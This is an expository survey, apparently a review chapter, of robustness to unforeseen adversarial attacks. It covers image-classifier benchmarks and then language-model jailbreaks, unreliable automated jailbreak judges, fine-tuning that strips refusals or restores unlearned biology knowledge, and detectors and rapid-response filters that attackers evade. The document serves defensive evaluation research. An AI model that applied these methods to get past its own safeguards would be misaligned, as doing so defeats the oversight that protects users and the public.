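*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used 18 of the collection's attacks to test a new method, and held them out of training. Latent adversarial training applies harmful changes to the values in a hidden layer of the network instead of to the pixels, because a failure that is hard to trigger with any known type of image may be easier to trigger from inside. Casper and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for one more pass through ImageNet with each method they compared. The best combinations of ordinary accuracy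 and accuracy under the held-out attacks all came from latent training.

In the same experiment, most of the versions of the network that Casper and colleagues saved during ordinary adversarial training on Lp attacks were less robust to the held-out attacks than the network had been at the start. Both kinds of Lp training raised UA2 in the 2023 results, but Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because some of their own runs did improve. The short training may also have mattered, since a single pass could disturb what a network has learned without making it robust. A developer therefore can't assume that a little Lp training will help against other attacks.

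### Attacks that stop being unforeseen

The designers anticipated some of these objections. Kang and colleagues wrote that their attacks were not exhaustive and that robustness to them did not guarantee robustness to every possible attack. They compared the benchmark to other tests on data that differ from the training data, where researchers have learned a lot from a varied sample of differences. Kaufmann and colleagues present UA2 as a better measure of progress than Lp accuracy. Both replies are reasonable if the alternative is to test only with L-infinity attacks, which would have missed the fall in mUAR under heavier training.

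The attacks' variety is limited because one team designed them all using the same method. Every core attack starts from an existing photograph and uses gradient search to adjust a bounded set of numbers. This leaves out people who crop a video, film it off a television or submit a completely different picture. The test also applies one distortion at a time, although an attacker could add snow to a warped picture.

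A second difficulty is that every developer can learn what the attacks are once they are published. Kang and colleagues advised developers not to train on the six test attacks, so that mUAR would stay meaningful, and encouraged them to train on others. Kaufmann and colleagues made this a rule and supplied the eleven extra attacks for tuning. These measures address direct training on the test attacks, but they do less to stop researchers from selecting defences by their test scores. A researcher who tries twenty defences and publishes the one with the highest UA2 has fitted the choice to the eight attacks, even if no model was trained on them.

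By 2025 some researchers were treating the core attacks as known. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used all eight core attacks for both training and testing, along with L2, L-infinity, a warping attack and a recolouring attack. They broke no rule, because they were studying a different problem and didn't report UA2. In their setting, attacks become known one after another, and the developer retrains the deployed model each time. A defence succeeds if its loss under the worst known attack stays below a strict limit, except during a grace period after each discovery, when a looser limit applies.

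Retraining a model on a new attack tends to weaken its resistance to the old ones. Dai and colleagues counter this by penalising how far an attack can move the network's output scores. They prove that these movements bound the difference between a model's losses under two attacks, even when each attack allows changes that the other doesn't. In a sequence that included L2, warping and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the attacks by 5.48 percentage points.

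Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on the defence being tested. The eight core attacks can still serve as a held-out test for a model whose developers did not take them into account. Casper and colleagues used 18 of the benchmark's attacks this way in 2024. A developer who reads the literature will already know about the core attacks, so that developer's model needs to be tested with newer ones.

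## Benchmarks that score the worst of many attacks

UA2 and mUAR are averages, so a model can get a respectable score on either and still fail completely against one attack. In 2023 Dai and colleagues released MultiRobustBench, which tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against 180 attacks and ranks them separately by average and worst result. A different classifier leads each ranking, and every worst-case score is close to zero.

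### The defender's knowledge set

In Dai and colleagues' game, the learner builds the model and knows certain attacks, which form its knowledge set. It may use only these attacks, both in training and in choosing between models. If the restriction covered only training, the learner could still pick a defence by its accuracy under the test attacks.

The learner wins if the model's error is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error any permitted model could reach. If that lowest error is 60% and $\gamma$ is 1.2, the learner wins with an error of up to 72%. This rule is lenient when the attacks are very hard. If the best permitted model is wrong on 95% of images, a learner whose model is wrong on all of them would still win, because its error is only about 1.05 times the lowest possible.

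With full knowledge, the learner knows every attack that will occur, as in most research on combinations of Lp attacks. With partial knowledge, the learner knows some of them. With no knowledge, the learner knows none of them, for example when it prepares for invisible pixel changes and the attacker puts a conspicuous patch on the image. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for images, because attackers can always reuse published attacks. The models on their leaderboard were trained against at most 11.6% of the test settings, so none had full knowledge.

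### Two ratios and a stability constant

The two rankings use the mean and the minimum of the competitiveness ratio over the attacks. Dai and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy by training three small specialist networks against each attack and averaging their results.

The stability constant measures whether a model's accuracy drops sharply when a known attack gives way to a new one of similar difficulty. The strength $s(A)$ of an attack is the error rate of a specialist trained against it. With $K$ as the full set of attacks and $K_L$ as the learner's knowledge set, the constant is

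$$\max_{\substack{A\in K_L,\;B\in K\\0<|s(A)-s(B)|\leq 3\%}}\frac{|\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)-\mathrm{Acc}(f,B)|}{|s(A)-s(B)|}$$

A lower value is better. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy under a known attack of strength 30.0%. Under an unseen warp of strength 32.0%, its accuracy is 50%, so the drop in accuracy divided by the difference in strength is 20/2 = 10. Under an unseen recolouring of strength 30.1%, its accuracy is 65%, and the ratio is 5/0.1 = 50. The constant is the larger ratio, 50, although the model lost far more accuracy under the warp.

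Such near-ties seem to have determined the published constants. Among models trained on attacks, the constants range from 458 to 5,823, and the leader of the worst-case ranking has 4,947. That model's accuracy on unattacked images is 72.47%, so the two attacks behind its constant can hardly have differed in strength by more than 0.015 of a percentage point, or one or two of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Variation regularisation, which penalises features that move under attack, lowered the constant in all three comparisons with the same training without it. Its designers intended this effect, but small errors in measuring strength could change the constants considerably.

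### Progress on the average, failure on the worst

The benchmark covers 16 defended models and nine attack types: L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, two attacks on the JPEG form of the image, recolouring, two kinds of warp, and an attack limited by an estimate of visible difference. Each type has 20 strengths, giving 180 attacks on each model and 2,880 evaluations in total. The scores also include unattacked images as one more setting. The table shows the leading models in 2023.

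| Ranking | Defence | Accuracy on unattacked images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Meta Noise Generation with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | L2 training with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Meta Noise Generation | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | Perceptual training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
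| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | 2.47 |

Manifold regularisation uses no attacks in training. It penalises a network whose internal activity changes when random noise alters the image.

Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes is right 10% of the time under any attack, and all 16 models did worse than that against their worst attack. *Position*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, cites the leading figure as 3.30% robustness, but this figure is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialists' accuracy under the same attack. If the specialists reached 40%, the model's accuracy was about 1.3%.

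A program that answered "cat" to every picture would top the worst-case ranking. It would be right on 10% of images under every attack, and since no specialist can exceed 100%, its worst-case ratio would be at least 10. The three models with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest accuracy of all 16 models on unattacked images. A reader therefore needs both columns of the table to judge a defence.

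The two warps, StAdv and Elastic, were the hardest attacks. StAdv moves each pixel separately by a small amount, while Elastic bends the image more smoothly. The best average ratio was only 50.35 across the StAdv strengths and 38.48 across the Elastic strengths. None of the top three models in the average ranking had the best score on either attack.

Dai and colleagues then trained their own networks to see what would help. Longer perceptual training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because the networks did worse against the Elastic attack. Adding Elastic to the training attacks made little difference. A million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst-case ratio about the same, except with L2 training, where it fell. Larger networks, which usually do better in tests against a single Lp attack, generally did worse on both ratios.

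*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) improved on existing ways of training against several attacks at once by training the network to be about equally robust to each attack. Accuracy under combinations of attacks rose from 16.9% with the best existing method to 23.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.4% to 25.9% on handwritten digits. These gains are large, even though Tramèr and Boneh proved that resistance to one attack can exclude resistance to another. The networks still failed on about three quarters of the images.

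### Whether the strongest attacks preserve the label

The main finding counts against the models only if people would still give the attacked images their original labels. Dai and colleagues intended to include only attacks that do not visibly change an image's class, and they published samples at every strength, but they report no test in which people labelled the images. The strongest settings allow L2 changes of up to 2.5, five times the common limit for CIFAR-10, and L-infinity changes of up to about 25 brightness steps, compared with the usual 8.

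People correctly labelled 92.0% of the elastically warped photographs in ImageNet-UA. But CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so a warp may destroy more of what identifies the object, and the limits in the two benchmarks are not comparable.

Dividing by the specialists' accuracy gives some protection, because if a warp made the object unrecognisable, the specialists should also fail and the ratio would allow for it. High specialist accuracy at the decisive setting would therefore be good evidence that the image still contained the information needed to label it. It wouldn't be proof, because a specialist can learn to ignore a change that people consider important, as the digit classifiers did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment.

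The average ranking is much less sensitive to this problem. If one setting with a ratio near zero were invalid, removing it would raise the leader's average from 67.76 to about 68.1, but could completely change a model's worst-case score.

### One distance in place of a list of attacks

Perceptual adversarial training, the method behind the first two models in the worst-case ranking, does not require a list of attacks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aimed to train against every change that people cannot see. Since nobody can compute that set, they used a neural network to measure the difference between the original and altered images, and limited that difference.

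Their measure, LPIPS, works as follows. A network processes both images, and the program records the activity in its internal layers. It rescales these values so that no layer or position dominates, and joins them into one long list, $\phi(x)$. The distance is the L2 distance between the two lists:

$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2$$

The perturbation set contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and training minimises the worst loss in that set, as in other adversarial training. The search is harder than for an Lp attack because the set has an irregular shape. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the search leave the set but charge it for doing so. It maximises

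$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of exceeding the limit. A faster version of this search keeps the training time close to that of ordinary adversarial training.

To check LPIPS distance against human vision, they showed people an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths. The share of people who noticed a difference correlated closely with LPIPS (0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so the distance may still be wrong for individual images. They also asked only whether the images looked the same, not what the images showed.

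Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four attacks that it hadn't used in training. The table compares it with other kinds of training. "All four" is the share of images that the network labels correctly under all four attacks, and the last column gives accuracy under the strongest search for images within the perceptual limit.

| Training | Unattacked | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
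|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, separate distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

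One perceptual model measured distance with the network it was training, and the other used a separate network, AlexNet. The first matched the accuracy under attack of the model trained on all four attacks, with similar accuracy on unattacked images. The second did better under attack but was more than 12 points less accurate on unattacked images. Perceptual training also took about a quarter of the time. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a JPEG attack added, the perceptually trained model classified 32.5% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

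The four attacks lay largely inside the set that the perceptual models trained on, although they were nominally new to those models. Laidlaw and colleagues call most existing threat models "near subsets" of the set of invisible changes. Nearly every ImageNet image that was vulnerable to an L2 attack or StAdv was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. They also found that LPIPS distances were similar for all five kinds of attack, so one moderate limit covers them. MultiRobustBench likewise classes the method as partial knowledge.

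Laidlaw and colleagues could reply that they meant to cover many attacks without listing them, and the table supports them on that. But the test provides little evidence about attacks outside the set, such as visible patches, which they deliberately leave out. Perceptual training beat L2 training by only 1.2 points on the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, several of which are plainly visible.

On CIFAR-10, the second perceptual model classified at least 28.7% of images correctly under each of the four listed attacks, far more than random guessing would. Its near-total failure on MultiRobustBench must therefore come from other attacks or higher attack strengths, which makes the missing check on labels more important. The same model reached 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, while a network trained specifically against StAdv reached 53.9%. A specialised network's accuracy can therefore be well below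 what is achievable, and a competitiveness ratio based on it is then too high.

### Updating the model after each new attack

*Position* concludes from results like these that no single model is likely to resist all current and future attacks. It proposes judging a defence partly by how quickly the developer can repair it. Developers of language models also make such repairs when they update safeguards. In one version of the proposal, continual adaptive robustness, the developer retrains the deployed model each time someone discovers a new attack, and has a grace period to bring the model's loss back under the strict limit.

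In their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, L-infinity and recolouring attacks in turn. After introducing each attack, they trained the network further for a tenth as long as the original training. They used one known attack at a time during this extra training, choosing those with high recent error more often. They ran the sequence with and without their penalty on changes in the network's output scores.

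| New attack | Penalty | Accuracy under it before the update | After the update | Under the worst known attack, after | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | No | 2.08% | 54.27% | 48.13% | 2.40 |
| StAdv | Yes | 48.23% | 65.14% | 55.83% | 3.47 |
| L-infinity | No | 14.38% | 33.38% | 28.96% | 2.27 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 15.36% | 36.59% | 35.68% | 2.87 |
| Recolouring | No | 62.52% | 68.05% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
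| Recolouring | Yes | 72.16% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.35 |

The penalty helped most before the first update, when it raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%. It helped much less before the L-infinity update, partly because retraining against StAdv in the first update had reduced the penalized network's accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 34.00% to 15.36%.

The number of hours per update understates what an attacker can gain. Suppose someone submits 1,000 images an hour, all altered with StAdv. About 979 an hour would succeed against the first network and 518 against the one with the penalty. During the update, about 2,350 would succeed against the first network and 1,800 against the second. If the developer took a week to notice the attack, about 165,000 and 87,000 more would succeed in that week. The formal requirement excludes this period because the grace period begins when the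 defender discovers the attack. Dai and colleagues list monitoring for unknown attacks as future work.

An attacker with more attacks to choose from would also cause more errors. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues let the attacker pick the most effective of 12 attacks for each image, including the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. A network trained only on L2 attacks classified 0.10% of images correctly, and adding the penalty raised this to 5.94%. An L-infinity-trained network with a penalty based on random noise had the best result in that comparison, 8.36%. However, using the random-noise penalty during updates often lowered accuracy under the worse of the old and new attacks.

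Training has to keep including old attacks for the model to stay robust to them. When the developer retrained only on the newest attack and used no penalty, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.17% after the L-infinity update and to 3.93% after the recolouring update. With the penalty, it fell from 61.5% to 47.33% and then to 25.77% after the same updates.

The initial training and three updates with the penalty took 26.86 hours in total, and the updated network reached 34.92% under the worst of the four attacks. Training a new network on all four attacks, with one chosen at random for each batch of images, took 13.15 hours but reached only 30.76%. Training on the worst attack for every image reached 37.44% but took 61.09 hours. A developer who already has a deployed model can install an update after about three hours, much sooner than either new network would be ready.

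The results were weaker on other data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty generally didn't improve the updates. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the initial training and updates took about 3.6 hours in total, and the network reached 42.62% under the worst of the four attacks. Training a new network on the worst attack for every image took 14.60 hours, and that network reached 55.31%.

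## Language models: do results on known attacks predict results on new ones?

The image benchmarks have a correct label for every picture, so a program can count a classifier's errors. Large language models write text in reply to a prompt, and most of their answers have no such label. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and often add filters that screen prompts or answers. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply anyway.

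*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that methods from image research carry over badly to language models. Limits on pixel changes are meant to keep an image's correct label the same. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to, and researchers almost always allow any prompt. They still need exceptions, because a model that follows an instruction to repeat a harmful passage from the prompt gives the attacker no new information.

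Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be harmful requests and $M(p)$ the model's answer to a prompt $p$. Let $H(r,a)$ be 1 if the answer $a$ really gives the help that $r$ asks for, and 0 otherwise. With $\mathcal{X}$ as the set of all prompts, the worst-case success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p\in\mathcal{X}}H(r_i,M(p))$$

A test instead reports the attack success rate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p\in P}J(r_i,M(p))$$

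where $P$ contains the prompts that the tester tried and $J$ is a judge's verdict on each answer. Leaving out prompts can only make the model look safer, as in image tests. A judge's mistakes can move the result either way. A successful attack on an image classifier proved that the classifier had failed, but a successful jailbreak proves this only if the judge is right.

The search for bad prompts is also harder. Gradients are useful for images because pixel values can change gradually, but a prompt consists of separate words. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated searches do. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of safety for language models than for image models.

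Some attackers can also change the model. If a developer has published a model's parameters (weights), the model is called open-weight. Anyone can download it and fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. This wasn't a concern with image classifiers, because an attacker who retrained one to make mistakes would only have spoiled a private copy. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model gains from retraining a private copy and doesn't care if it loses other abilities.

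### Mistakes by the judge

Researchers produce too many answers for people to read, so they usually have another language model judge them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judging methods, which define success differently, so the same answer may count as a success under one and a failure under another. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can score almost perfectly by filtering answers with a model similar to the judge, because both miss the same harmful answers.

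Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though about 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would therefore flag about 117 answers in total, and the chat model that found the fewest would flag six or seven.

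Attacks can make automated judges less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The labellers considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the answers were harmful, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of another's. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them were wrong about the same answer.

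Attacks that make many attempts profit most from these errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $q$ of harmless answers, independently each time. The chance that it flags at least one of $n$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 1,000 and the attacker makes 10,000 attempts, at least one false success is practically certain. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

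The near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases. StrongREJECT had already removed the answers it scored as harmless, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The judges would do better on a model's unfiltered answers. The audit also can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. The audit's labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to help, even if the instructions would not have worked, so the share of answers useful to an attacker may be below 22%.

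### Weight changes as a stand-in for unknown prompts

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided needing a judge in their main experiment by using multiple-choice questions. They studied unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, here biology with dangerous uses. If a model has lost the knowledge, no prompt should bring it back. They asked whether an evaluator could estimate the effect of unknown prompts by tampering with the model (altering its weights or the values it computes internally).

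The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They tested each model against five attacks through the prompt and six through tampering, and used none of the five prompt attacks during unlearning. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and for the best version from each of five methods.

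| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After unlearning, most of these models seemed to have lost the knowledge, and the prompt attacks recovered little of it. Fine-tuning restored most of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. The tamper-resistant model resisted fine-tuning, but it wrote so poorly that this was of little practical value.

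Che and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways, changing either all the weights or a small added set, and took the better result. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with a secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, known only to the co-authors connected with the institute. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models. The secret attack is the better test because the other researchers could not have tuned their methods to it, and fine-tuning fell short more often against it.

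The effective sample is smaller than 65 because the models were far from independent. They all came from the same original, and 64 of them were versions saved during eight training runs. A short round of fine-tuning also isn't guaranteed to outdo every prompt. On the original model, which isn't among the 65, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%.

An upper bound can also be too loose to be informative. Representation rerouting resisted prompt attacks better than RMU (28% against 34%) but resisted tampering less well (66% against 57%). The tampering result would mislead a developer choosing between them for a service that hides the weights.

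Milder forms of tampering, such as removing some of the weights or fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, were better at predicting which models would resist prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks from four other attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 if all four used prompts and 0.83 if some used tampering. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks and 65 models. This suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses, which would explain why results on known attacks help predict results on new ones.

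A smaller experiment tested jailbreaks on nine models with different refusal training. Fine-tuning tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks, so its success rate was again a rough upper limit on theirs. Nine models were too few to show whether the success of tampering reliably predicted the success of prompt attacks.

The estimate covers attempts to recover suppressed knowledge or get past refusals by prompting small models like these. It would fail if a prompting method drew out more than brief fine-tuning does, or if a defence blocked fine-tuning but left prompts effective. It also doesn't measure the protection that separate filters around a model provide, because changing the weights bypasses them.

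### Fine-tuning for harm before release

For a model whose weights will be public, tampering directly tests what attackers can do. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for the open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 families mention no such attacks. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

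Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability did not suffer. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises, with access to a terminal.

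Testing the model as released would have badly understated what it could do. It scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

To judge whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss was dangerous, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices real help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model, with browsing.

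Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The model still performed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network intrusions without hints. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think this many attempts would be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

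Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with better data or tools could exceed their result, and OpenAI can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

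OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, since the study informed its decision to release the model. It kept the fine-tuned weights and most training details private, which is sensible for safety but prevents outsiders from checking how hard the researchers tried to elicit the model's worst behaviour. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was small, but warned that a series of releases, each adding little risk, could together reach a dangerous level.

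### Splitting attacks by date

When researchers withhold known attacks to test a defence, their choice of which ones to withhold can make the defence look good or bad. They can make this choice less arbitrary by training the defence on attacks that appeared up to a certain date and testing it on later ones. This also shows whether later attacks resemble earlier ones closely enough for old examples to remain useful.

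Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how well a detector caught later jailbreaks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

In a study by Piet and colleagues, a detector still caught more than 94% of attacks after nine months, but the choice of attackers helped. The study covered handwritten jailbreaks that fit in a single message and could be reused with any harmful request, and it assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. For part of the data, the researchers sampled each day's jailbreaks according to their votes on a public website, so popular old ones could keep turning up in later months. The result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform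 against automated attacks, long conversations or attackers who test new wording against it.

When data is split by date, the later attacks may also be new examples of known types rather than new types. In network security, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that one intrusion detector caught 99.5% of later examples of attack types it had trained on, but only 69.6% on average when a whole type was withheld from training.

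Another difficulty is that new attacks can differ from earlier ones in type as well as date, as in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026). Its researchers froze a defence for models that read both images and text, then added four more attacks six and a half weeks later. All four worked through the image, but only two of the seven earlier attacks did. After comparing the new attacks with those two, the researchers concluded that the difference in results came from the use of images, not the date. The four attacks also came from existing literature, so they were new only to the defence.

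*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), which studies flaws in the software that lets language models act on a computer, has a cleaner design. The researchers wrote their detection rules from 229 security notices published before 1 April 2026. They collected 217 later notices only after the rules were final and tested the rules on them once, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit the test. Jailbreaks are harder to date than software flaws, which come with public dated notices, because the inventor of a jailbreak may keep it secret for months.

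Other recent tests still rely on known attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) withholds each of ten sources of jailbreaks in turn, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and outside submissions. The benchmark's designers chose attacks from eight categories partly to discourage developers from preparing for a fixed list.

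### Learning from the first attacks

If some new attacks will always get through, a developer can try to limit how long each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for jailbreaks, noting that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences, such as representation rerouting, within hours of release. Continual adaptive robustness later applied a similar idea to image classifiers.

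The test used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that screened prompts. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy, then retrained the filter on similar examples that another language model generated in up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. Retraining reduced the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of new variants by a factor of more than 15. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Across the same strategies and the new variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the generated examples and 1.3% with all of them.

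The variants were close relatives of attacks the defender had seen. For instance, the filter was trained on requests written in one simple code and then tested on requests in another. Peng and colleagues did not withhold a whole strategy, so the factor of 15 is evidence only about attackers who modify a method the developer has already caught, not about those who use a completely new one. They also used an automated judge to decide which attacks had succeeded. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may find ways around it.

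In later work, Piet and colleagues tried to make the updates routine by retraining their detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The method works if each new jailbreak is similar enough to an old one for the detector to catch it. The detector would classify a completely new kind as harmless and then be trained on that mistake.

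Piet and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, which takes the suspicious part of a prompt, combines it with questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. It missed more attacks overall than the detector (4.1%, with false alarms on 1% of harmless requests), but it found some automated attacks that the detector had missed. It also needs a reliable judge of whether the answers are harmful.

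The security company Sangfor described such a cycle in a commercial product in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). By its own account, it deployed a filter on 30 March and, from April to June, watched for threats that got past it. It selected six for retraining. Three used new ways to disguise requests, such as rewriting them in classical Chinese, and the other three concerned harmful subjects that the original filter didn't cover. The company then trained six successive versions of the filter.

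All of these systems depend on someone noticing the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues say rapid response is suited to countering misuse that takes many exchanges with a model, because the developer then has time to step in. They consider it inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause serious harm.

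## Attackers who adapt to the defence: contests, re-tests and the game of Go

A benchmark of held-out attacks fixes the attacks before the test begins, but a real attacker can study the defence first and change method after each failure. Tests with adaptive attacks allow this, so they come closer to the worst case, though their results depend on who attacks and how hard they try.

### A prize for an unbroken classifier

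Brown and colleagues designed their 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest for attackers who adapt to the defence. A single confident mistake would break a defence, but a model could abstain on an attacker's picture without penalty.

The task had to be easy so that nobody could blame a failure on its difficulty. People can reliably tell a bird from a bicycle, and ordinary networks can label every image in a normal test set correctly.

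To exclude ambiguous images, at least three people would judge each submitted picture. Each judge would have to say that it definitely showed one of the two objects and definitely not the other, and be confident that no other judge would disagree. The object would have to be real and fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off by the edge. Hardly anyone could dispute an error under these rules, but they also bring back a threat model because they limit which pictures count. For example, a picture of a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van would not count, although a self-driving car has to recognise such a bicycle.

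Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. Every few weeks a review board would choose promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. Defenders could also fund these prizes themselves. The organisers would publish the attacks weekly, and a new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks before it could enter.

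Surviving for ninety days is little evidence of how hard attackers tried, though. A weak defence could last that long if no skilled attacker bothered to examine it. The prizes were meant to prevent this, but Brown and colleagues had not yet decided how large they would be.

Before the contest, the organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. To show that a good result in the warm-up would prove little, they built a deliberately worthless defence. It added slight random noise to each image and reported only the winning class, without a confidence score. Both pixel attacks failed against it, although the classifier was no better at recognising birds. One of them follows the boundary between the two classes, which the noise kept moving. The other estimates a gradient from small changes in the confidence scores, which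 the defence did not report.

The open contest was to start once defences had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. No results from it seem to have appeared, so it is useful as a test design but provides no evidence about how robust classifiers are.

### Re-tests of published defences

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attack defences that others have published. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke image defences that had looked robust only because the original tests had used weak searches. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although many of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

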